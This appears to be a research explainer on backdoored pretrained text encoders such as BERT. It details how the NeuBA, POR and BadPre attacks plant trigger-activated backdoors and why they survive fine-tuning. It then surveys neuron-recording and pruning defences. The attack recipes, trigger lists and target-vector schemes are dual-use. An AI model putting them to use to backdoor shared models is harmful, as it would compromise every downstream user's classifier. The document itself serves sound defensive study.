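# Finding and pruning the neurons that carry backdoors in pretrained encoders

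## Backdoored encoders and their feed-forward neurons

A pretrained encoder is a neural network trained on a large body of general data to turn an input, such as a sentence, into a vector of numbers. Other people download it, add a small classifier and train the two together on their own task, such as sorting film reviews by sentiment or filtering spam. This creates a security problem, because whoever publishes an encoder can first train a hidden behaviour into it. A task-agnostic backdoor changes the encoder's output whenever a trigger (a particular token, phrase or image patch) appears in the input, and classifiers built on the encoder inherit the flaw whatever their task. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) report in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* that they could freely upload such encoders, openly labelled as backdoored, to the public model repository Hugging Face, and that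 the company confirmed the threat was serious.

One proposed repair is to prune individual neurons. If the backdoor relies on neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary text but respond to the trigger, a defender could find and remove them. Success depends on how concentrated the backdoor is in a few neurons and how much accuracy on ordinary text the encoder loses without them.

### Inside the encoder

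Most of the experiments use BERT, a text encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). Its pretraining needs no human labels. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, picks 15% of them at random, hides most of those, and trains the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. A second task trains the network to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Training the smaller model, BERT-base, took four days on 16 specialised chips.

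Fine-tuning takes far less time than pretraining, an hour or less for the tasks in the BERT paper. It starts from the pretrained parameters and adjusts all of them on labelled examples of the new task. Every input begins with a special token, [CLS], and the last layer's vector at that position, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, represents the whole input. The classifier applies a single matrix, with one row per label, to this vector. The matrix entries are the only new parameters, and they start at random values. An attacker who controls the [CLS] vector therefore controls the classifier's entire input.

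BERT-base consists of 12 transformer blocks stacked on one another. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, applies to each position separately and identically. In BERT the feed-forward part computes

FFN(x) = GELU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the 768-number vector at one position. The matrix W₁ and the bias b₁ expand it to 3,072 numbers, GELU transforms each of these separately, and W₂ and b₂ bring the result back to 768. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the function as an alternative to ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) gives the formula as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls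 below z. A large positive input passes through almost unchanged and a large negative one comes out close to zero, but in between the curve dips to about −0.17. A neuron in BERT therefore rarely outputs exactly zero, so any cutoff between "active" and "inactive" is partly a matter of choice.

A feed-forward neuron is one of those 3,072 middle units. With 12 blocks, BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of them, and each has a separate activation at every position of the text. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the formula as a sum: each neuron's activation multiplies that neuron's own output vector, and the block adds up the 3,072 products and b₂. Each neuron has 768 incoming weights, one bias and 768 outgoing weights, or 1,537 parameters in all. Together the neurons have about 56.7 million parameters, a little over half of the model's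 110 million. Setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero deletes it, because its term then drops out of the sum.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets a neuron's incoming weights in this formula as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights as the value the neuron writes when the pattern occurs. Under this interpretation, a backdoor could consist of a handful of keys that match the trigger, with values that push the output where the attacker wants it. But the formula doesn't require this. Thousands of neurons could each contribute a little, and attention could account for much of the effect.

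### Three ways to train a backdoor in

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, call their attack NeuBA, for "neuron-level backdoor attack". The name is misleading in this context, because the neurons in question are the entries of the encoder's output vector and not the feed-forward units. The attacker picks a few triggers and assigns each one a target vector, a fixed output that the encoder should give whenever the trigger is present. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

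L = L_BD + L_PT

L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss on clean text, which keeps the encoder useful. For L_BD, the attacker inserts a trigger into each clean passage and penalises the distance between the encoder's output and the trigger's target vector. For BERT, Zhang and colleagues used six mathematical symbols as triggers (≈, ≡, ∈, ⊆, ⊕ and ⊗), which seldom occur in prose, and trained for 40,000 steps on text from books. The same method worked on image encoders, with small chessboard patches in a corner of the image as triggers.

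Shen and colleagues reach the same end by a different route. Their attack goes by the name POR, for "predefined output representation", their term for the target vector. The attacker makes two copies of a clean encoder, freezes one as a reference and trains the other. On clean text, the loss is the mean squared error between the two copies' outputs, summed over all tokens. On triggered text the same term applies to every token except [CLS], whose output the loss pulls towards the target vector v instead:

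L = Σ MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′) + MSE(T_CLS, v), with the sum over all tokens other than [CLS]

Tᵢ is the output at token i of the copy being trained, and Tᵢ′ is the frozen reference's output at the same token. The procedure used 280,000 passages, with 20,000 for each of nine triggers and 100,000 clean ones. This is a tiny fraction of the data pretraining requires, so an attacker can start from someone else's published encoder.

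*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that aims simply to make later classifiers fail and uses no target vector. The attacker continues BERT's masked-word training on a mixture of clean text and text containing a trigger (one of the rare strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb"). The correct answer for clean text is still the hidden word, but for text with a trigger the attacker replaces it with a random word. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two labels, triggers cut accuracy to 51.26%, while a classifier built on clean BERT still scored 92.20% on text with the same triggers. On MNLI, a three-label task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from about 84% to 33%.

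Both figures are close to chance, as one would expect if the output no longer carried information about the sentence. This is probably because the random labels bear no relation to the surrounding text, so the encoder's best prediction is the same for every triggered passage. Using antonyms as the false answers did not work, and accuracy on triggered SST-2 text stayed at 92.32%. Chen and colleagues suggest that an antonym fits the same contexts as the original word, so training on it corrupts very little.

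The attacks all use losses that constrain the encoder's output but not which internal parts produce it. This matters for pruning because if a backdoor ends up in a small set of neurons, that is a by-product of training and not something the attacker had to specify.

### Why the backdoor survives fine-tuning

The backdoor survives fine-tuning even though fine-tuning changes every parameter of the encoder. The usual explanation is that the changes are small and that, if the trigger never occurs in the task data, no example penalises the link between the trigger and its target vector.

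Zhang and colleagues tested this by grouping possible triggers into four levels of rarity. Level 1 tokens occur in the fine-tuning data, level 2 tokens don't occur there but have similar input vectors to tokens that do, and levels 3 and 4 are progressively further from the data. Level 1 triggers did much worse than the rest, succeeding less than 20% of the time on Enron, a spam-detection task. The success rate rose and varied less as triggers got further from the fine-tuning data.

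Common words can also work as triggers. Shen and colleagues planted several in an encoder, fine-tuned it on 8,000 Amazon reviews, and counted how many insertions it took on average to flip a classifier's answer. "The" took only 1.72 insertions, though it occurred 40,124 times in those reviews, while "useful", which occurred 128 times, took 3.46. Triggers were weaker when they were relevant to the task. In a second experiment, on review sentiment, "bad" took 14.8 insertions and "great" 8.40, while the neutral "can" took 2.13. Shen and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning changes how the encoder treats words that help to predict the label and leaves the others mostly alone. A rare trigger is still safest for an attacker, but a defender who checks only rare tokens could miss a common one.

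Fine-tuning on enough data does erase the backdoor. In the same study, most triggers began to weaken at 128,000 examples, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. Most of the classification datasets that Shen and colleagues found on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples. Training on a small dataset for 25 passes did not help much. Higher learning rates helped in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who warn that they can also hurt performance on clean text.

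The attacker cannot choose in advance which label a trigger will produce. For a target vector v, a linear classifier computes the scores Wv + b and returns the label with the highest one. W starts at random, and fine-tuning adjusts it to separate the vectors of clean examples. The target vector is not among them, so its label depends largely on the random starting point and the path of training. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with five random seeds, the label produced by a given trigger changed from seed to seed, although the trigger usually forced that seed's label in close to 100% of cases.

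Attackers plant several triggers with target vectors far apart to make it more likely that the triggers reach different labels. Shen and colleagues note that if v gives the scores Wv + b, then −v gives −Wv + b, which is the closest an attacker can come to reversing the decision without knowing W or b. One of their schemes divides the vector's 768 entries into three equal parts and fills each part with either +1 or −1, which makes eight vectors for eight triggers. In ten runs on AG News, a dataset of news items in four classes, the eight triggers together reached 95% of the labels on average. Once the classifier is deployed, the attacker only has to query it to learn which label each trigger produces.

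### Measuring the attack

The attack success rate (ASR) has a precise definition in the work of Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*. Take a trigger t and a label c, and insert t into every test input whose true label is not c. Then

ASR(t, c) = number of these inputs that the classifier assigns to c ÷ number of these inputs

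A trigger's ASR is its highest value over all labels, since the attacker does not fix the label beforehand. The average ASR is the mean over a set of triggers, and the maximum ASR is that of the most successful trigger. The maximum matters more to a defender because an attacker needs only one working trigger. Clean accuracy is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger.

Zhu and colleagues applied these measures to the encoders that the three teams of attackers had released. They fine-tuned each encoder on SST-2, on AG News and on HSOL, a collection of posts for detecting hate speech and offensive language. They inserted one trigger word into each test input.

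| Attack on BERT-base | Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Maximum ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | SST-2 | 92.20 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NeuBA | HSOL | 95.51 | 83.43 | 100.0 |
| NeuBA | AG News | 91.59 | 84.66 | 99.63 |
| POR | SST-2 | 91.87 | 99.43 | 100.0 |
| POR | HSOL | 95.63 | 99.02 | 99.92 |
| POR | AG News | 91.16 | 67.71 | 97.39 |
| BadPre | SST-2 | 91.54 | 99.05 | 99.34 |
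| BadPre | HSOL | 95.51 | 98.45 | 99.04 |
| BadPre | AG News | 91.20 | 98.03 | 98.84 |

Classifiers built on clean BERT scored 91.82%, 95.35% and 91.96% on the three tasks, so no backdoor lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.8 percentage points. A user who checks only clean accuracy will not notice the backdoor. The BadPre rows show that an attack designed only to cause errors can drive nearly every triggered input to one label.

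POR's average attack success rate (ASR) on AG News is 67.71%, but its maximum is 97.39%, so some of its five triggers had weakened badly while at least one still worked almost perfectly. In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues give 99.88% as the "average attack success rate" on the backdoored BERT before repair, but this is the mean of NeuBA's three maximum ASRs. The mean of its three average ASRs is 89.4%.

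Undefended rates also vary between tests. Shen and colleagues tested the NeuBA encoder on Hugging Face too and measured an average ASR of 31.0% over the six symbols, with one symbol at 98.7% and the others below 30%. They were comparing a rival attack with their own, but the low average may have more ordinary explanations. They put the trigger at the start of the text, and the classifier's random initialization may have had a different effect. Text length matters too. In their tests of POR, one insertion was nearly always enough on SST-2, where texts average 23 words, while a set of much longer emails needed about six. Tests of whether a repair lowers the ASR should therefore use the same task, text and triggers before and after the repair.

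Even a perfect repair does not bring the ASR to zero. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a good classifier also gets some clean inputs wrong, and the metric counts those mistakes as successes for the attacker. Suppose a sentiment classifier with no backdoor mislabels 5% of positive reviews and 11% of negative ones. Its clean accuracy on a balanced test set is 92%, and its ASR for any harmless inserted word is 11%, because the definition takes the worse label. More generally, with K classes of equal size and accuracy A, the ASR averaged over target labels is (1 − A)/(K − 1), and the highest value cannot be lower than that. The ASR is therefore at least 8% for a two-class task at 92% accuracy, and at least 3% for a four-class task at 91%. An ASR of 10% may be as good as a clean model's on SST-2, but on AG News it may mean that some of the backdoor remains.

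### Who does the repairing

The literature describes two kinds of defender with different resources. Zhu and colleagues consider the maintainers of a platform such as Hugging Face, who would repair an encoder once, before anyone downloads it. The maintainers do not know what tasks people will use it for, and they have only auxiliary text, which is unlabelled and unrelated to those tasks. In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used 20,000 samples from a corpus of books. The maintainers may not know whether the encoder has a backdoor, so the repair must also do little harm to a clean one.

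In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the defender is a user who has already fine-tuned the encoder and repairs the finished classifier with data from the task. This user can record which neurons the task needs, measure clean accuracy directly and fine-tune again after the repair. The platform can do none of this for tasks it has never seen, because a neuron that is barely active on novels may matter for classifying news. However, a successful repair by the platform protects all downstream users rather than a single classifier.

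Both teams tried versions of fine-pruning, which deletes the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean data and then fine-tunes what remains. Zhu and colleagues caution that their setting differs from the earlier one, even where the pruning method is much the same. If a user achieves a low ASR with task data, that is therefore weak evidence that a platform could do so with auxiliary text. Neither the user nor the platform can count on knowing the trigger or the target vector.

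## Recording activations on clean and triggered text

To find the neurons that respond to a trigger, an experimenter makes pairs of texts that differ only by the trigger, runs both texts in each pair through the encoder, stores the activations and compares them. This requires no labels, classifier or fine-tuning, so a platform could do it with auxiliary text. There are several ways to do each step, and they can produce different lists of neurons for the same encoder.

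### Making and running the pairs

Each pair consists of an ordinary passage and a copy with the trigger inserted. Zhang and colleagues build the training data for their backdoor the same way. The two texts otherwise match in topic, style and wording, so any difference in activation comes from the insertion. Comparing clean film reviews with triggered news items would mostly reveal neurons that distinguish films from news.

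Even a meaningless insertion changes the activations slightly, because it moves every later word by at least one position and BERT adds a different vector to its input at each position. A text already at BERT's limit of 512 tokens also loses its last token, which is a reason to use shorter texts.

The experimenter should switch off dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of the network's values to zero, because it would make two runs on the same text give different activations. BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward activations at each position, which take up about 147 kilobytes at four bytes each. Storing one position per text for 20,000 pairs of clean and triggered texts therefore takes about 5.9 gigabytes, and storing every position of 25-token texts takes about 147 gigabytes. Running totals for each neuron need far less space, but the experimenter must then decide in advance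 how to compare the activations.

### Which units to record

Feed-forward neurons are the obvious units to record because the defender would prune them. Zhu and colleagues record them in all 12 blocks, after GELU. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead records the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per position in BERT-base.

A change in a block's output is harder to act on. Each of the output's 768 entries combines contributions from all 3,072 feed-forward neurons, the attention output, and the block's input. Any of these could have caused the change, and setting the entry to zero would remove the useful contributions along with the harmful ones. Block outputs do include the direct effect of attention, which a record of feed-forward neurons leaves out. They are better suited to detecting and correcting triggered texts as they arrive, as Yi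 and colleagues wanted to do, than to pruning.

Researchers use the word "neuron" for both kinds of unit, as the name NeuBA shows, and a finding about one kind need not hold for the other. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), a study of feed-forward neurons, notes that several earlier studies of linguistic properties used the word for the entries of the encoder's vectors.

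### Which position to record

The experimenter must also pick a token position or combine several. Zhu and colleagues use [CLS], whose final vector goes to the classifier. This is clearly right in the last block, where feed-forward activations at other positions cannot affect the prediction. Using [CLS] also suits POR, whose training loss keeps the final outputs at all other tokens close to their original values.

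In earlier blocks, a recording at [CLS] could miss part of the backdoor. A neuron that detects the trigger token would fire at the trigger's position, and attention would carry the result to [CLS]. The recording would include the neurons that receive this signal but not the one that detected the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this route by comparing attention in BERT sentiment models with and without a backdoor. In the backdoored models, attention was normal on clean text but concentrated on the trigger tokens when they were present, while the same tokens attracted no special attention in the clean models. These models were all for one task, so attention may work differently in an encoder with a task-agnostic backdoor.

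Recording at the trigger's position would record the neuron that detects the trigger, but the clean text has no token there for comparison. The experimenter can put a harmless word in the same place in the clean text and compare the activations. If the tokenizer splits the trigger into pieces, the experimenter also has to combine them, as the attention study does.

Averaging a neuron's activation over all tokens avoids having to choose a position, but it dilutes local effects. If the activation rises by 5 at one of 25 tokens and stays the same elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.2, and in a text of 250 tokens by 0.02. Taking the maximum instead would preserve the spike, but in long texts it would also pick up many spikes unrelated to the trigger.

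### What "inactive" means under GELU

An inactive neuron adds nothing to the block's sum under ReLU. Under GELU it can still add something, mostly when its input is only moderately negative:

| Input z | ReLU(z) | GELU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.170 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the difference as one between gating an input by its sign, as ReLU does, and weighting it by its size.

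Zhu and colleagues count a neuron as active if its value after GELU is greater than zero. Since Φ(z) is always positive, GELU(z) is positive exactly when z is, so a neuron counts as active exactly when its entry in xW₁ + b₁ is positive. Under this rule, an inactive neuron can still have an effect. A neuron with an input of 0.01 counts as active and outputs 0.005, while one with an input of −0.75 counts as inactive and outputs −0.17, which is 34 times as large in magnitude. A trigger could also remove almost all of a neuron's contribution by pushing its input from −0.75 to −4, and the neuron would count as inactive both times.

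The rule comes from *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021), where the formula for the feed-forward part uses ReLU. With ReLU, a neuron's activation is positive exactly when the neuron contributes to the output, so the problem doesn't arise.

One solution is to convert the encoder to ReLU. *MoEfication* (2021) describes converting BERT-Large by changing the activation function and continuing the pretraining on Wikipedia and books. The converted model's accuracy was 93.1% on SST-2 and 84.8% on MNLI, compared with 93.5% and 85.2% for the original, and its neurons still activated sparsely. But the extra training could weaken or rearrange the backdoor in a suspect encoder, and the experimenter would then be measuring a different encoder.

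### A threshold or a continuous difference

A threshold at zero also discards information about size. Four invented neurons show the effect:

| Neuron | Activation on clean text | Activation on triggered text | Status with a threshold at zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 3.00 | Trigger-only | +3.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 4.00 | Active on both | +3.50 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | Trigger-only | +0.02 |
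| D | 2.00 | −0.10 | Active on clean text only | −2.10 |

The threshold puts A and C in the same group, although C has barely changed, and it misses B, which changed the most. The alternative is to average the change over all pairs. For neuron j and trigger t,

dⱼ = mean over texts x of [aⱼ(x with t) − aⱼ(x)]

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) discusses a measure of this kind, "trigger-activated change", and calls it an oracle metric, since computing it takes triggered data that a defender normally lacks. Work outside security has also favoured continuous values. *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning* (2024) considers recording only the sign of each activation but uses the raw value because it contains more information.

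A raw difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the neuron varies on clean text. Yi and colleagues estimate each neuron's mean and standard deviation on clean text and call a value abnormal if it is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a neuron averages −0.10 on clean text with a standard deviation of 0.02. A value of −0.02 on triggered text is four standard deviations above the mean, but a threshold at zero would miss the change because both values are negative.

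In a BERT classifier with a backdoor for SST-2, Yi and colleagues found some units whose distribution shifted when they added the trigger and others whose distribution hardly moved. They used the share of abnormal units to identify triggered texts. Over four datasets and four attacks, a triggered text scored higher than a clean one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cutoffs of two, four and five standard deviations gave between 92% and 96%, so the choice of cutoff mattered little. However, they tested task-specific backdoors and measured block outputs. Feed-forward activations cannot fall below −0.17 but can rise far above zero, so the bell curve behind the three-deviation rule fits them poorly. For feed-forward neurons, percentiles of the clean activations would probably work better.

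Yi and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations on triggered text close to those on clean text. This training greatly reduced the overall distance between the two sets of activations, but some neurons remained far from their clean range. Averaging over all neurons could therefore make a backdoor look weaker than it is, so a comparison should keep the results for individual neurons.

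A large change in a neuron's activation may have little effect if the neuron's outgoing weights are small. Multiplying |dⱼ| by the length of the outgoing weight vector gives the size of the average change the neuron adds to the block's sum, which is a fairer basis for comparing neurons.

### The overlap ratio

With a threshold, an overlap ratio can summarise the comparison in a single number. If 1,000 neurons are active on triggered text and 700 of them are also active on the clean versions, the ratio is 700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.7, and the other 300 neurons are trigger-only.

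The ratio does not count neurons that the trigger switches off. It is 0.7 whether the trigger switches off 200 of the 900 neurons active on the clean text or 2,000 of 2,700. Su and colleagues instead use a symmetric measure, the cosine similarity of two lists of zeros and ones, which equals the number of shared neurons divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. It gives 700 ÷ √(1,000 × 900) ≈ 0.74 in the first case and about 0.43 in the second.

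An overlap figure needs a baseline from a comparable change to the input, because low overlap is not suspicious in itself. Su and colleagues applied their measure to soft prompts, trainable vectors placed in front of a text to steer a model towards a task. In RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, two prompts trained for the same task from different random seeds had an average similarity of only 39.4%, and prompts trained for different tasks averaged 21.4%. These figures can't be used to predict the overlap for a trigger, because two trained prompts differ far more than two texts that differ by one word.

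The choice of layers also affects the result. Su and colleagues used only the top three layers because they found that higher layers were more specific to the task. A single ratio over all 12 blocks could hide a sharp change in a few of them. Computing a ratio for each block would show where the change begins.

With many texts, the experimenter also needs a rule for when a neuron counts as active on the whole dataset. *Unnatural language processing* (2023), a study of machine-generated prompts, counts a unit as activated if its value is above zero in more than 20% of cases. Zhu and colleagues average activations over all texts in their pruning experiments but do not specify how they combined texts for the overlap ratio. These rules can give different results. A neuron that outputs 2.0 on 5% of texts and −0.1 on the rest averages 0.005, so it is active by the average but inactive by the 20%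 rule. A rule that counts a neuron as active if it fires on any text would, with enough texts, include most neurons in both groups and push the ratio towards 1. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to compute the ratio for each pair of clean and triggered texts and then average the ratios.

### The pilot experiment on BERT

Zhu and colleagues used the overlap ratio to test whether triggered text activates its own group of neurons in a backdoored encoder. They took the idea from *Finding Skill Neurons*, which they cite for the finding that pretrained models activate different groups of neurons on different tasks. They reasoned that a backdoor might also have its own group of neurons, since learning it is unrelated to the original pretraining task.

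They recorded the feed-forward neurons of all 12 blocks at the [CLS] position and counted those with a value above zero after GELU. The texts came from SST-2, HSOL and AG News, and each triggered copy contained one trigger:

| Attack | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | cf | cf | mn |
| NeuBA | ≈ | ≡ | ≡ |

For each attack, they compared the backdoored BERT, the same encoder after their own repair, and a clean BERT. The overlap was high in clean BERT and low in the backdoored encoders, and repair raised it.

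The result for clean BERT shows that an odd word in the text does not by itself activate a very different set of neurons, so the attacker's training must have caused the low overlap. But a backdoor spread over thousands of neurons could produce a low overlap just as easily as a concentrated one. In these two attacks, the trigger replaces the final [CLS] vector with a target vector whatever the text. Once an early block has altered the vector at [CLS], the neurons in every later block receive a different input, and many will switch on or off as a result. Experimenters have to remove neurons and measure the effect to find out whether the backdoor is concentrated or spread out.

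Damage to the backdoor and smaller weights are two possible reasons for the higher overlap after repair. The repair continues the pretraining while penalising large weights. In BERT, Zhu and colleagues apply the penalty to W₁ in every block and leave the biases fixed. As W₁ shrinks, xW₁ + b₁ moves towards b₁, which is the same for every text, so any two texts would tend to activate more similar sets of neurons, with or without a backdoor. The repair also made the attacks much less successful, so part of the increase probably reflects damage to the backdoor. Measuring the overlap between unrelated clean texts before and after the repair would help separate the two effects.

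The pilot used only one trigger per dataset for each attack and did not include BadPre. The triggers also varied by dataset, so a difference between datasets could come from the trigger as well as the texts.

### Controls

The paired test needs two controls, because an inserted word can change activations for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. One is to give a clean encoder text containing the same trigger, as Zhu and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues expect a clean encoder's output to be nearly the same with and without the trigger, and this control tests whether its internal activations are too.

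Ideally, the clean encoder is the one the attacker started from, because its neurons then correspond roughly to those of the backdoored copy and the experimenter can compare them one by one. Encoders pretrained from different random starting points lack this correspondence, although their overall ratios are still comparable. Zhu and colleagues could use the standard BERT-base because all their backdoored BERT models derive from it, but a defender who doesn't know where an encoder came from may have no suitable clean version.

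The other control is to run the backdoored encoder on text with a harmless rare word inserted. Zhu and colleagues report no such test, so it remains possible that the attacker's training made the encoder more sensitive to rare tokens in general. The control word should be about as rare as the trigger. It should also have the same number of tokens and go in the same place, so that it shifts later words by the same amount.

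It can be hard to know whether a control word is harmless. An experimenter testing "cf" in the POR encoder might choose "tq" as the control, but "tq" is also one of its triggers. Words that the attacker never chose may also work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tests substitute triggers on backdoored versions of two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and concludes that more than one word can set off the harmful behaviour. Encoders such as BERT may behave differently, but it is safer to use several control words and report each one separately, so that an accidental trigger stands out instead of distorting the average.

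Together the controls give four overlap ratios. The figures here are invented:

| Encoder | Trigger inserted | Harmless rare word inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Backdoored | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The ratio is lower in the backdoored encoder than in the clean one, by 0.05 for the harmless word and by 0.37 for the trigger. The difference, 0.32, is the part of the effect specific to the trigger in the backdoored encoder. If the harmless word had also produced a ratio of 0.55 in the backdoored encoder, the neurons would be responding to rare words in general, and the recording would give no reason to connect them with the backdoor. When the neurons of the two encoders correspond, the same subtraction works on each neuron's dⱼ.

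All of this requires a trigger that the defender knows or can recover. Recovery is difficult for task-agnostic backdoors. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues found that direct searches for the trigger hardly converge, so they searched for the target vectors instead and found 239 of 252 planted backdoors. A defender with no trigger can record activations only on clean text and has to rank the neurons from those.

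## Ranking neurons when the trigger is unknown

With triggered text, a defender can rank neurons by the paired difference dⱼ. A defender who has only clean text, or no text, needs a different score. Each available score depends on an assumption about how backdoor neurons differ from the rest.

Researchers developed most of these scores for image classifiers, where the defender usually has some labelled images. These classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, whose channels each slide a small set of weights over the image and output a map of where a pattern occurs. Many also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and variance and stores running averages of both during training. A platform with a BERT encoder and auxiliary text has no labels, and the encoder has no convolutional channels or batch normalisation. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues noted in *Backdoor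 Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) that there was still a lack of pruning defences designed for vision transformers, which apply BERT's architecture to images.

### Low average activation

The simplest score is a neuron's average activation on clean text:

āⱼ = mean over clean texts x of aⱼ(x)

Fine-pruning uses this score because it assumes that a neuron serving only the trigger is inactive on clean text. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) describes the usual procedure for images. The defender ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer and deletes them, starting with the lowest-scoring, until accuracy on clean validation images drops noticeably.

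The ranking doesn't require labels, batch normalisation or convolutional channels, so a platform without labels can compute it for all 36,864 feed-forward neurons of BERT-base from auxiliary text. The stopping rule does require labels, so the platform must find another way to decide how many neurons to delete.

GELU complicates the ranking slightly because its outputs can be negative. A neuron that always outputs −0.15 ranks below one that always outputs zero, even though deleting it would change the block's sum. Ranking by mean absolute activation would instead put the neuron that outputs zero at the bottom.

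A more serious problem is that a backdoor neuron may also be active on clean text. Four new invented neurons show what happens if the defender can delete two:

| Neuron | Mean activation, clean text | Mean activation, triggered text | Paired difference | Order of deletion by dormancy | Order of deletion by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 4 |
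| C | 0.60 | 2.80 | 2.20 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4 | 3 |

Ranking by dormancy selects B and A. Deleting B achieves nothing, and C, which is left in place, accounts for 2.20 of the 5.24 units of activation that the trigger adds across the four neurons. Ranking by paired difference selects A and C, which account for 5.19 of those units. But deleting A and C also removes 0.61 of the 1.51 units of activation on clean text, so it could reduce accuracy more than deleting B and A. A defender without the trigger has only the clean column, where C differs from D only in being slightly less active.

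Neurons like C probably exist. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) deleted the filters (the sets of weights behind channels) of backdoored image classifiers one at a time and measured the loss on clean and on triggered images. Deleting some filters harmed both the clean task and the backdoor, and they call these filters hybrid. They call filters that matter to neither task redundant, as B would probably be. Every large network has redundant units, so a low average activation is weak evidence that a neuron is involved in a backdoor.

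### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Wu and Wang propose a score that measures how much damage small changes to a neuron's weights can do. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, multiplies each neuron's incoming weights w and its bias b by factors close to 1. The neuron's output becomes

h = g((1 + δ)w·x + (1 + ξ)b)

where x is the layer's input and g the activation function. The defender searches for the values of δ and ξ, for all neurons at once and each between −ε and ε, that most increase the classification loss on clean images. The assumption is that these changes can activate backdoor neurons without the trigger, so the neurons most sensitive to them are the likely culprits.

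Suppose w·x = −1.0 and b = 0.8 for some clean image. The sum is −0.2, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the search can change the first term to −0.6 and the second to 1.12, which raises the output to 0.52. If w·x were −5.0, the same percentage changes would give −3.0 + 1.12 = −1.88, and the output would still be zero. The search therefore works best on neurons that are already close to firing, although changes in earlier layers can also bring a neuron closer.

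Wu and Wang tested the idea on three versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The two backdoored versions made more errors than the clean one for the same ε. Most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's label, although none of the images contained a trigger.

To choose which neurons to delete, the method learns a mask m for each neuron, between 0 and 1, by minimising

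α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b)

Here L is the classification loss on clean images, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's factor, and the maximum is over all allowed δ and ξ. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second favours masks that leave the network hard to disturb. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2.

With 500 labelled images, ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2, the mean ASR over six attacks fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Fine-pruning with the same images left a mean ASR of 21.3%, and 65.4% for an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. The scores may not explain all of this difference, because fine-pruning removed neurons only from the last convolutional layer and also retrained the network. Dropping the second term of the formula tests the scores more directly. Without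 that term, no mask came close to zero and the ASR stayed high during the optimisation, so the changes to the weights help to separate the neurons.

The search can also be too strong. Against the blending attack, using ten search steps instead of one raised the ASR after pruning from 0.46% to 31.34%. Wu and Wang attribute this to too many neurons looking suspicious at once. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) reports that the method also fails to locate backdoor neurons when clean data are scarce.

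The obstacle to using the method on BERT is its loss L, which requires a classifier and labels. BERT's architecture and normalisation don't prevent its use, since Wu and Wang write the formulas for fully connected layers and treat batch normalisation as a special case that needs an adjustment. A platform could replace L with BERT's masked-word loss, which takes its labels from the text. This might expose BadPre, which corrupts masked-word predictions. It would probably do worse against POR, which changes the output at [CLS] but barely affects it at the masked positions.

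Another substitute is how far the [CLS] vector moves when the weights change. This would pick up a POR neuron, but also every ordinary neuron that influences [CLS]. Both ideas would need testing on encoders with known backdoors before a platform could rely on them.
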